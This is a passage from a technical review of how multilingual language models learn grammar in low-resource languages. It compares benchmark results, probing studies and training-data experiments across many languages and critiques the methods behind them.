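| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |

Newer models have not closed the gap. Of the six models, the base version of Gemma 4 does best in the lowest tier, with 68.6%, and it reaches 98.9% in the highest. For Gemma 3, the margin between the correct and altered sentences is at most one natural-log unit in 2.6% of the pairs in the highest tier and 14.2% in the lowest. But a tenth of the pairs in each tier have margins of about 14 or more, so the model separates some low-resource pairs as decisively as English ones.

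### What post-training costs

Post-training might erode a model's grammar in the languages that it mostly leaves out. To compare losses between tiers, Chen and Jumelet divide the drop in accuracy by how far the base model was above guessing:

loss = (A_base − A_post) / (A_base − 0.5)

In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, English accuracy falls 3.0 points from 99.2%, losing 6% of its 49.2-point margin over chance (50%). Hebrew falls 7.9 points from 92.2%, losing 19% of its 42.2-point margin. The lowest tier loses the largest share of its margin in this model, 20.6% on average, compared with 7.1% in the highest tier.

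The conclusion that post-training hurts low-resource languages most depends on that normalisation. In percentage points, the lowest tier loses the least in the table above, because it had so little above-chance accuracy to lose. The normalised figure is also uncertain. It leaves out 12 of the 36 languages, where the base model did no better than guessing, and its 95% confidence interval (12.8% to 28.1%) overlaps the next tier's.

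Tracking individual pairs through post-training gives stronger support. In Gemma 4, post-training turned 14.5% of all pairs from right to wrong and only 2.9% from wrong to right. Among pairs with the same base-model margin, the odds of switching from right to wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high in the lowest tier as in the highest, in all six families. However, these odds count only losses, and a model with less reliable knowledge of a language would probably change its answer on more pairs in both directions.

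Part of the loss may also come from a difference in format rather than from post-training, because Chen and Jumelet scored the base models on bare sentences and the post-trained models on sentences in the chat format they are designed for. The loss varies between model families, from 1.4% in TinyAya, a small multilingual model, to 30.9% in Gemma 4. The developers haven't published their post-training methods, so the reason for the difference is unknown.

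### The languages in the lowest tier

The lowest tier's 65% average doesn't only reflect today's small languages, because ten of its 36 languages no longer have native speakers, including Gothic, Hittite, Phrygian, Church Slavonic and Ancient Egyptian. Eleven of the 36 have fewer than 50 sentence pairs, yet each counts as much in the average as Church Slavonic, which has 4,166. The base Gemma 3 averages 72.0% on the tier's 12 largest test sets, compared with 66.7% on the whole tier.

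Tupinambá, an extinct language of Brazil, has nine pairs, and Gemma 3 passes one. Warlpiri, a living language of Australia, has twelve, and Gemma 3 passes two. Random guessing would get about half right. Scores this low suggest that something systematic favours the altered sentence, perhaps a word form that is more common or has fewer tokens, though the sets are small enough for chance to play a part.

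The tiers are based on counts of web text because the models' developers haven't released their training data. These counts are a poor guide to how well a model handles a language that resembles a bigger one. Middle French and Ancient Hebrew are both in the lowest tier, but Gemma 3 scores 97.3% and 92.6% on them, presumably because it has learned so much from modern French and Hebrew. In Erzya, a living low-resource Uralic language of Russia, it scores 51.7%, which is no better than guessing.

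### Telling the model which language it is

Testing a model on sentences without context may underestimate its ability in a language. Chen and Jumelet put a short cue before each pair, such as *Dies ist ein Satz auf Deutsch* ("This is a sentence in German") or the Welsh equivalent, *Dyma frawddeg yn y Gymraeg*. Average accuracy across the post-trained versions of the six largest models rose from 78.3% to 80.6%.

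Chen and Jumelet conclude that native-language cues recover hidden knowledge in low-resource languages. The gain is real but small, at 2.1 points in the lowest tier and 2.4 in the next one up across all 23 post-trained models. In 13 languages of the lowest tier, the cue was a shortened or borrowed phrase instead of a full translation, and excluding those languages raises the tier's gain to 2.8 points. One AI model wrote the cues and another checked them, so some may contain errors that reduce the gain.

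Most of the benefit seems to come from simply naming the language. The same cue written in English raised the six-model average to 80.1%, half a percentage point below the native-language version. The cue may therefore help the models identify the language but do little to help them use grammatical knowledge they couldn't otherwise access.

### Words that need a negation

Agreement is one of the most common patterns in any language that has it. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a much rarer pattern, in which words like "anymore" need a negation or something close to it, such as "hardly". "She does not drink milk anymore" is fine, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. "Ever" is less strict and also works in questions. Polish and Turkish have a tighter rule, in which the word for "nobody" requires a negated verb, as in Polish *Nikt nie przyszedł*, literally "Nobody didn't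 come".

The benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. The researchers took sentences containing such words from treebanks and two specialist collections, then removed or replaced the negation. For example, the Turkish for "Ahmet didn't do anything" becomes ungrammatical when *yapmadı* ("didn't do") changes to *yaptı* ("did"). Native speakers reviewed samples in 17 languages and found no proper contrast in 9.6% of their judgements. The rate was highest in English, at 30%. The researchers corrected or removed faulty pairs.

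These are the results for six of the languages. The first average covers twelve multilingual models, and the last column is a baseline that only counts sequences of up to five words in about a gigabyte of text:

| Language | Pairs | Twelve models | Gemma 3, 27 billion | Goldfish, 1 GB | Word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 92.9 | 62.3 |
| German | 428 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
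| Turkish | 813 | 94.6 | 97.8 | 93.2 | 40.7 |
| Slovak | 294 | 84.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 50.0 |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 30 | 83.1 | 96.7 | – | 60.0 |
| Icelandic | 47 | 77.7 | 93.6 | 91.5 | 53.2 |

Icelandic, Nynorsk and Slovak have the lowest average scores, and all three have much less text than English or German. For Llama, Qwen and Aya, scores rose with the amount of web text in a language. The relationship was not significant for Gemma or for Apertus, a model with about 40% non-English training text, so a weaker score in Icelandic is avoidable. The benchmark can't show how models do in languages with even less text, because nearly all its languages needed a treebank of at least 100,000 words to be included.

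Güven and colleagues tested six models on both kinds of pair in 28 languages. The models averaged 94.4% on agreement and 89.7% on the negation words. The gap was widest in Icelandic, at 86.4% against 66.7%. Much of this gap comes from EuroLLM, which passed 3 of the 47 Icelandic negation pairs. Without EuroLLM, the Icelandic averages are 90.1% and 78.7%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 11.

Guessing does not explain a result like EuroLLM's. Removing a negation shortens the sentence, and shorter sentences tend to have higher total probabilities, so a model with little knowledge of Icelandic may just favour the shorter one. In the seven languages with both types of pair, multilingual models passed 93.1% of pairs where another word replaced the negation and 90.8% of pairs where the negation was removed.

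Models don't seem to need huge amounts of text to learn the rule itself. Seven single-language models, each trained repeatedly on about 20 million words, all ended well above chance. The Turkish model learned most slowly. Turkish marks negation with a suffix inside the verb, and one tokenizer gives *duymadı* ("didn't hear") and *duymayı* ("hearing") the same first piece, *duyma*, so a model has to tell from the next piece whether the verb is negative.

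### Following who did what in 12 languages

A model can pass a minimal pair without understanding the sentence. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension with short scenarios such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", followed by a question about whether Mary deceived Lucy. Answering requires working out who acted and who was affected, the part of meaning that the probing studies in the previous section barely tested.

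Linguists adapted 40 English scenarios into 11 other languages, each working in a native language. Forty people per language answered every question three times, and GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 40 separate runs. These are the estimated accuracies in percent:

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
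| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Spanish and Italian scored higher than English in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, while in Grok-3 English was statistically tied with both. Catalan is the study's example of a lower-resource language that beat English, but it clearly did so only in GPT-4o, and Chen and Jumelet place it in their second-highest tier. The result still matters when choosing which language to compare others against, because English can have the most training text without scoring best.

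Japanese was near chance despite having plenty of text, and Moskvina and colleagues point to writing systems and tokenizers as likely reasons. The study measured a language's size by its number of speakers, which is a poor guide to the amount of training text. Languages closer to Spanish did better, but the researchers chose Spanish as the reference point because it had scored highest, so that choice accounts for part of the pattern. The study used only 40 scenarios, and running a model on them 40 times doesn't add new sentences. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

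Unlike the minimal pairs, this test requires the model to answer in words, so a wrong answer may again come from trouble with the instruction rather than the sentence.

### When a probe and a choice disagree

Sentence-probability tests and probes fail in different ways, so a language can look strong on one and weak on the other. For example, if the tokenizer splits a verb's correct form into three pieces with probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.7, the form's probability is their product, 0.021. The model fails the pair if the wrong form is a single token with a probability of 0.03. Its vector for the subject may still mark the noun as plural clearly enough for a probe to detect this every time. Sentence probabilities depend on word frequency, length and spelling as well as grammar, whereas a probe can ignore those factors because it is trained on labelled examples of one property.

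Agreement also requires the model to encode whether the subject is singular or plural, connect the subject with the right verb and raise the probability of the matching form. A probe for the noun's number tests only the first of these steps. The clearest case of a model encoding information without using it is still the small Llama in Ahmad and colleagues' study, which judged Arabic claims no better than chance, although a probe could predict from the model's vectors whether they were true.

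The reverse also happens. On the Hindi sentences of *IndicSentEval*, no probe for subject number scored much above 0.70, but even the smallest base Gemma 3, with 1 billion parameters, chooses the grammatical sentence in 96.4% of the Hindi pairs in MultiBLiMP. The models and sentences differ, but it is hard to believe that masked and next-word models both fail to encode whether a Hindi subject is singular or plural. The sentence-choice result is the better evidence here, and the low probe scores probably reflect the probes' small training set and doubtful labels.

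A model can also pass a pair without knowing the grammar it tests. The baseline that only counts word sequences passes 89.5% of the Finnish negation pairs, because the replacement words almost never occur in those contexts. Güven and colleagues therefore recommend such a baseline for every benchmark of this kind. The multilingual models they tested averaged 94.5% on the pairs the baseline passes and 87.7% on those it fails, and the second figure is better evidence of grammatical knowledge.

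Güven and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Jaap Jumelet and others trained a probe to tell contexts that allow words such as "ever" from contexts that don't. The probe also worked on types of context missing from its training, but it covered only English. Applying it to Icelandic and Slovak would show whether models that fail the negation-word pairs there haven't learned which contexts allow these words, or have learned it and still give the wrong sentence the higher probability.

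## How the amount of training text relates to the results

When models choose between a correct and an altered sentence, they do better in languages with more web text. Probe scores are less closely related to the amount of text, as the *IndicSentEval* results for Telugu and Urdu showed. More text may still improve encoding, but other differences between languages may hide the effect. Researchers have looked for this effect by comparing many languages within one trained model and by training new models on chosen mixtures of languages.

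### Seventeen languages in BLOOM

Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, probed two versions of their next-word model, with 1.7 billion and 176 billion parameters. They picked 17 languages that were in the training text and had a treebank. For 38 grammatical features, such as number, mood and case, a logistic regression probe predicted whether a sentence contained a particular value of the feature. In the number task, for example, "Still, there are questions left unanswered" counts as plural.

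The researchers probed every layer, ran each experiment three times, and averaged the scores over layers and features. Their measure was weighted F1, which works out F1 for each possible answer and averages the results according to how common each answer is. For comparison they used random guessing and four classifiers that saw only counts of words, characters or tokens. These are the scores for 12 of the languages:

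| Language | 1.7 billion | 176 billion | Random guessing | Best count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Basque | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Spanish | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Catalan | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Bambara | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| French | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
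| Tamil | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Wolof | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Yoruba | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Bengali | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.76 |

English scores below all four Romance languages in the small model. In the large one, it scores about the same as French and below the other three. Bambara, a West African language with very little text, scores higher than English in both. Yoruba stays close to random guessing. In Bengali, a classifier that only counts tokens does much better than either model's probes.

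Le Scao and colleagues then tested which characteristics of a language go with its score. The table gives p-values, the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong by chance if there were none:

| Characteristic | 1.7 billion | 176 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of pretraining text | below 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Amount of data for the probe | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Language family | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
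| Latin or other script | 0.13 | 0.72 |

They suggest that the large model generalises better because its scores depend less on how much text it has seen in a language. This interpretation is weakly supported. They give no correlation coefficients, so the strength of the relationship between text and scores in the small model is unknown, and a high p-value in the large model doesn't show that the relationship is absent. Language family also overlaps with the amount of text, since the two Niger-Congo languages, Wolof and Yoruba, have little text and the Romance languages have plenty.

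The small model also scored significantly higher than the large one, which is surprising because larger models usually do better at choosing between sentences. Averaging over layers could produce this result, since the small model has 24 layers and the large one has 70. If a probe scored 0.90 at ten layers of each model and 0.50 at all the others, the small model would average (10 × 0.90 + 14 × 0.50)/24 = 0.67 and the large one (10 × 0.90 + 60 × 0.50)/70 = 0.56, even though their best layers are equally good. Le Scao and colleagues list comparing individual layers as future work.

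Each language has only some of the 38 features, so the averages for different languages also come from different tests, as in the 42-language study. Within most languages, the standard deviation of scores across features was 0.2 to 0.3, which is larger than the gap between English and any other language in the table.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline for unbalanced data. If 80% of sentences contain a value, always answering "yes" gives a weighted F1 of 0.71, higher than every probe score in the table except Urdu's 0.75. The researchers also say they probed the vector of the marker that opens a text. A next-word model computes that vector before it reads any of the sentence, so it would be identical for all sentences. Either the description is imprecise or the probes received almost no information about the sentences. The ranking of languages and the correlations calculated from it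 are therefore poor evidence about what BLOOM encodes.

### mBERT and the size of each Wikipedia

An older study, *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?* (Wu and Dredze, 2020), covers many more languages. It compared mBERT's performance with the size of each language's Wikipedia, which supplied the model's training text. The English file was 15.5 gigabytes and the Yoruba file was 10 megabytes. The researchers trained the whole model further on each task rather than training probes on frozen vectors, so the scores show how useful mBERT was as a starting point.

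Their widest test was recognising names of people, places and organisations in 99 languages. They compared mBERT with an earlier system that used no pretrained model of this kind. The scores are F1 in percent, averaged over the languages in some of the size groups:

| Size of Wikipedia | Languages | Earlier system | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–11 MB | 4 | 93.1 | 82.2 |
| 11–22 MB | 6 | 91.6 | 81.3 |
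| 22–44 MB | 19 | 83.2 | 77.4 |
| 44–88 MB | 12 | 88.0 | 85.8 |
| 177–354 MB | 15 | 84.7 | 91.3 |
| 707 MB–1.4 GB | 7 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| 1.4–2.8 GB | 6 | 89.1 | 84.3 |
| 15.5 GB (English) | 1 | 91.8 | 84.6 |

mBERT helped most in the middle of the range. In roughly the bottom 30% of languages it did worse than the earlier system, by 13.5 points in Yoruba, even though its developers had sampled the small Wikipedias more heavily. It also lagged behind in the largest languages.

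Wu and Dredze trained new models from scratch on Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian or Yoruba alone to test whether sharing a model with other languages was causing mBERT's weaker results in low-resource languages. The new models nearly always did worse than mBERT. The best Mongolian model scored 58.9 at recognizing names, against mBERT's 64.7. Adding Dutch text to an Afrikaans model raised its score from 90.9 to 91.9, still below mBERT's 93.4. Wu and Dredze concluded that the low-resource languages suffered from a lack of text and benefited from sharing a model.

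The Goldfish models beat far larger multilingual models on agreement in Northern Sami, which seems to show the reverse, but the tests differ. Learning which verb form goes with a plural subject probably takes less text than learning to recognise names, and Goldfish was trained on text from more sources than Wikipedia alone. Text collections have also grown a great deal since mBERT. XLM-R used web text instead of Wikipedia, which increased the amount of Mongolian text from 6 million tokens to 248 million.

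### Why the correlations don't settle the cause

Wu and Dredze's statistics show how a correlation can mislead. Taken alone, each doubling in the size of a language's Wikipedia went with a rise of 1.5 points in name recognition. But the labelled sentences also came from Wikipedia, so languages with a larger Wikipedia had more examples for the task. When the researchers put both quantities into the same equation, each doubling of Wikipedia size went with a fall of 1.4 points. This probably doesn't mean that extra Wikipedia text does harm, because the two quantities rise together so closely that the equation can't reliably separate their effects.

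The same problem affects probes. Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, retrained the smaller XLM-R and probed it in up to 44 languages. They correlated each language's best score with its amount of pretraining text, the amount of labelled data for the probe, and its syntactic distance from English. An asterisk marks correlations that were not statistically significant:

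| Probing task | Pretraining text | Data for the probe | Distance from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.26* | 0.46 | −0.32 |
| Finding which words are linked | 0.27* | 0.28* | −0.17* |
| Naming the link | 0.41 | 0.53 | −0.43 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.77 | – | −0.78 |

The amount of training data for the probe predicted part-of-speech scores better than the amount of pretraining text did. The last task used the same translated sentences in every language, so the amount of probe training data did not vary. On that task, the amount of pretraining text strongly predicted the score, but closeness to English predicted it just as well. The two explanations can't be separated with only 15 languages, many of them European languages that are close to English and also have a lot of text.

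Most current models' training data is undisclosed, so researchers have to rely on web counts like those behind Chen and Jumelet's tiers. These counts leave out books and licensed collections, and they don't show how often a developer repeats a small language's text. Even published figures can be wrong. XLM-R's team reported sampling each language in proportion to its amount of data raised to the power of 0.3, but according to Blevins and colleagues the model used 0.7. English would then have been sampled about 270 times as often as Assamese, not 11 times.

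### Related languages

A better test is to train many models that differ only in their training text. In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained 1,989 single-language models and 8,454 multilingual ones, covering 252 languages. Each multilingual model was trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of a target language, plus text from either the ten languages most similar to it or the ten least similar.

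They measured how well each model predicted new text in its target language. Since that figure means little on its own, they converted it into an equivalent amount of text. They first fitted a curve to the single-language models:

performance = c − a x^(−b)

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of the number of tokens, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. As x grows, the subtracted term shrinks and performance rises towards c, quickly at first and then slowly. Solving for x gives the amount of text a single-language model would need to match a given multilingual one.

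For languages with 1 million tokens of training text, adding similar languages improved the largest models (45 million parameters) as much as 33% more text in the target language would have. Adding dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more text would have. The smallest models gained only about 12%. Similarity in syntax accounted for 24.2% of the variation in performance, and including geographic closeness and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. Models therefore seem to transfer structure more than words to a low-resource language, which fits the evidence that they share grammatical features between languages. The help is modest, however, because a third more text still leaves a low-resource language with very little.

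Once a language has a lot of training text, adding more changes little, so results for French and English in finished models should differ less than their amounts of text suggest. Le Scao and colleagues used Pearson's correlation, which measures straight-line relationships and can miss one that flattens out.

Later work complicates the advice to train on close relatives. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on a group of mostly Slavic languages together with a large amount of English, Russian or both. English helped the smaller languages as much as Russian did when it made up no more than half of the training text. From about 60%, when little text in the smaller languages remained, Russian helped slightly more. Combining English and Russian worked best at every proportion.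 English web text covers more subjects, which may make up for its distance from Ukrainian or Bulgarian.

### Script

Sharing tokens with another language of the same script helps when a name or borrowed word means the same in both languages, and hurts when a shared token has different meanings. For example, *die* is an article in German and a verb in English, but the model represents both with the same vector until later layers distinguish them.

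*Copy First, Translate Later* (Körner, Matveev et al., 2026) reports such a mistake. When prompted to translate the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") into French, a model copied the first token, *irr*, and continued with *irréparable*. The first word pairs the model learned to translate correctly were also ones with shared tokens, so the overlap helped the model in some cases and misled it in others.

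The evidence on script is mixed. Foroutan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alastruey and others, which found that interference between languages depends mainly on script, not family. In the BLOOM study, script made no significant difference, but the study only compared Latin with all other scripts combined, so Arabic and Tamil were in the same group. Li and colleagues' probes for true statements did better in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. Shared tokens would help with facts about named cities far more than with agreement, so script may matter for some properties and hardly at all for others.

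### Competition for capacity and the quality of the text

Languages in one model also share its weights, which leaves less capacity for each language, especially in a small model. This "curse of multilinguality" is the usual explanation for why XLM-R's accuracy fell as the number of training languages increased from 7 to 100.

Chang and colleagues found that for a language with 1 billion tokens, the top of their range, adding another billion from other languages hurt performance as much as deleting 63% of the language's own text. In the smallest models the figure was 88%. Adding text from similar languages, which helps low-resource languages most, harmed these high-resource languages slightly more than adding text from dissimilar ones.

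The effect nearly disappears in bigger models. Foroutan and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, keeping 40 billion for English and dividing the rest among 25, 50, 100, 200 or 400 languages. When they kept the natural proportions of the web, the models' prediction error on English was the same with 400 languages as with 25 (2.678), and the average error in other languages was stable too. This is reassuring for French or Russian, but it is weaker evidence about the smallest languages, because under natural proportions languages 101 to 400 add so little text that they could hardly disturb the others.

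The researchers also tried the flattened sampling described in XLM-R's paper, which samples small languages more often and large ones less often. The error on English rose from 2.675 to 2.707, and the error in other languages rose by up to 0.1. They attribute this to text quality, because web text in low-resource languages tends to be noisier and oversampling shows the model the same noisy pages repeatedly.

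mBERT's results contain a likely example. A computer program wrote most of the articles in the Cebuano and Waray Wikipedias, which are far larger than the number of human editors would suggest. On names, mBERT scored 72.4 in Cebuano and 78.0 in Waray, while the earlier system scored 96.3 and 94.9. By size, Cebuano sits in the same group as Italian and Japanese. Millions of near-identical sentences evidently teach a model less than their number suggests.

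Evening out the mixture of languages doesn't solve the problem by itself. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) compared a model trained on South African languages with a second version trained on less English and Afrikaans and more of the nine Bantu languages. The balanced version generally did worse at classifying news and recognising names. On several other tasks both versions scored near chance, so they couldn't be meaningfully compared. The experiments in *Language Exposure Matters* (2026) used 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. A mixture moderately weighted towards one language gave better results in all three languages than equal shares did, though the advantage shrank when the imbalance became extreme.

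The researchers in these experiments measured prediction error or performance on practical tasks and did not train probes. A change in either measure may not reflect a change in how well the vectors mark case or number.

### Words in many pieces

Tokenizers split words into more pieces in most languages than in English. As a result, the model has to combine several pieces to represent a word, and a probe often has to predict a noun's case from the vector for a piece that also occurs in dozens of unrelated words. The words that Acs and colleagues probed had an average of 3.1 pieces in mBERT and 2.6 in XLM-R. In mBERT, the average was 2.05 for English and 4.75 for Greek, and it was above 3 in 22 of the 42 languages. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (2021) also reports that the two tokenizers split more than half of the words in many languages.

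There is some evidence that splitting words into tokens affects encoding. Probes on the token vectors that enter the first layer scored 82.2% in XLM-R and 80.0% in mBERT, but after one layer the gap was only 0.3 points. Acs and colleagues argue that if XLM-R's larger training text were responsible, its lead should persist in the higher layers, so they credit its larger vocabulary. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since more text would also give a model better token vectors. mBERT's recovery after a single layer suggests that the layers can compensate for much of the harm from splitting.

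Researchers disagree about whether the grammar of a language makes it harder to learn. The dispute is mostly about agglutinative languages such as Turkish, which string together endings with one meaning each. Fusional languages pack several meanings into one ending, and linguists usually count English among them. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, confirmed that models predict agglutinative languages less well, then tested three explanations:

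- Tokenizers might cut agglutinative words in the wrong places. In 22 languages the opposite was true. Tokenizers found the boundary of interest in 66% of agglutinative words and 53% of fusional ones.
- Tokenizers might use their vocabulary less efficiently. Agglutinative texts did need 3.5% more tokens, but this explained little of the gap.
- The models might have had less text than it appeared. Some languages need more bytes to express the same content, up to five times as many as English. In the Goldfish models, whose training text allows for this, the gap was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.077).

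Arnett and Bergen conclude that no language is harder for a model to learn because of its grammar, and that differences in the amount of training text explain the gap in performance between languages.

Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, reject that conclusion. The three tests used different languages, tokenizers and amounts of data, and only three languages appeared in all of them, so any of these changes could explain why the gap shrank. A p-value of 0.077 also does not show that there is no gap. They criticise the measure of tokenizer quality too, because it checks only one boundary per word, so a tokenizer that cuts "gathered" into eight single letters gets a perfect score.

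Their most basic objection is that perplexities of models of two languages aren't on the same scale, because the models predict different texts cut into different tokens. Perplexity, the measure of prediction error in this debate, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Even two correct English translations of the same Spanish sentence can have different perplexities.

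Poelman and colleagues propose another measure of difficulty, the variety of tokens that occur next to a given token inside a word. It is 2.1 for English, 4.0 for German and 7.1 for Finnish. Greater variety should make the next token harder to predict, but the researchers haven't yet tested the measure against any model's performance.

Where the tokenizer splits words may matter for grammar in particular. *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology* (2025) compares tokenizers for Telugu, Hindi and English. The algorithm used to build the vocabulary affected performance much more than whether the tokens matched meaningful parts of words. A better match helped only on tasks that depend on syntax. This is a reason to expect tokenization to affect probes for case and agreement more than probes for topic or sentiment.

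### Following a model through its training

Researchers can probe checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to see how its encoding of grammar and meaning develops as it sees more text. The languages, tokenizer and probes stay the same, so comparing checkpoints avoids many of the difficulties of comparing languages.

Blevins and colleagues saved 39 checkpoints of their XLM-R over 1.5 million training steps. The model learned most grammar very early. In every language, probes for linked words reached 98% of their best score within 20,000 steps. Judging whether one sentence follows from another took longer, over 100,000 steps in most languages. Probes trained on one language and tested on another reached 98% of their best score later still, after an average of 115,000 steps for linked words and 274,000 for the sentence task.

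In a number of languages, probes on the last layer scored worse towards the end of training, even though the model kept getting better at predicting hidden words in every language. The information had moved to other layers, and by the end of training the best layer beat the last one by 7.6 points at naming the links between words, on average across Czech, English, Hindi and Japanese. Researchers who probed only the last layer would mistake this shift for forgetting. The languages that declined most on one task were not the ones that declined most on another, so the decline isn't a special weakness of low-resource languages.

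Körner and colleagues tracked a next-word model with 1.7 billion parameters more closely, using 200 checkpoints. Half of its training text was English, and eight other languages each made up a sixteenth. After 9.5 billion tokens, the model chose the right sentence in over 90% of the agreement pairs in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, though it had been trained on only about 600 million tokens of each language other than English. A language with that much text in Common Crawl would be in Chen and Jumelet's second-lowest tier, where the large base models average 83%.

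A language model can learn grammatical agreement from as few as 600 million tokens of a language when that language has a fair share of the training data, its text is clean, and the data also includes close relatives. The experiment doesn't show which of these conditions made the difference. All nine languages are well resourced, so it also didn't test an agglutinative language with a small Wikipedia trained alongside them.

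Continued training comes closest to changing only the amount of text in a low-resource language. Researchers probe a finished model, train it further on text in that language, and probe it again. Aduah and Meyer made this kind of comparison between XLM-R and a version adapted to isiXhosa and three close relatives, but the gain in selectivity came from text in all four languages. To isolate the effect of the isiXhosa text, researchers would have to train a second copy of XLM-R on an equal amount of text from the three relatives alone.
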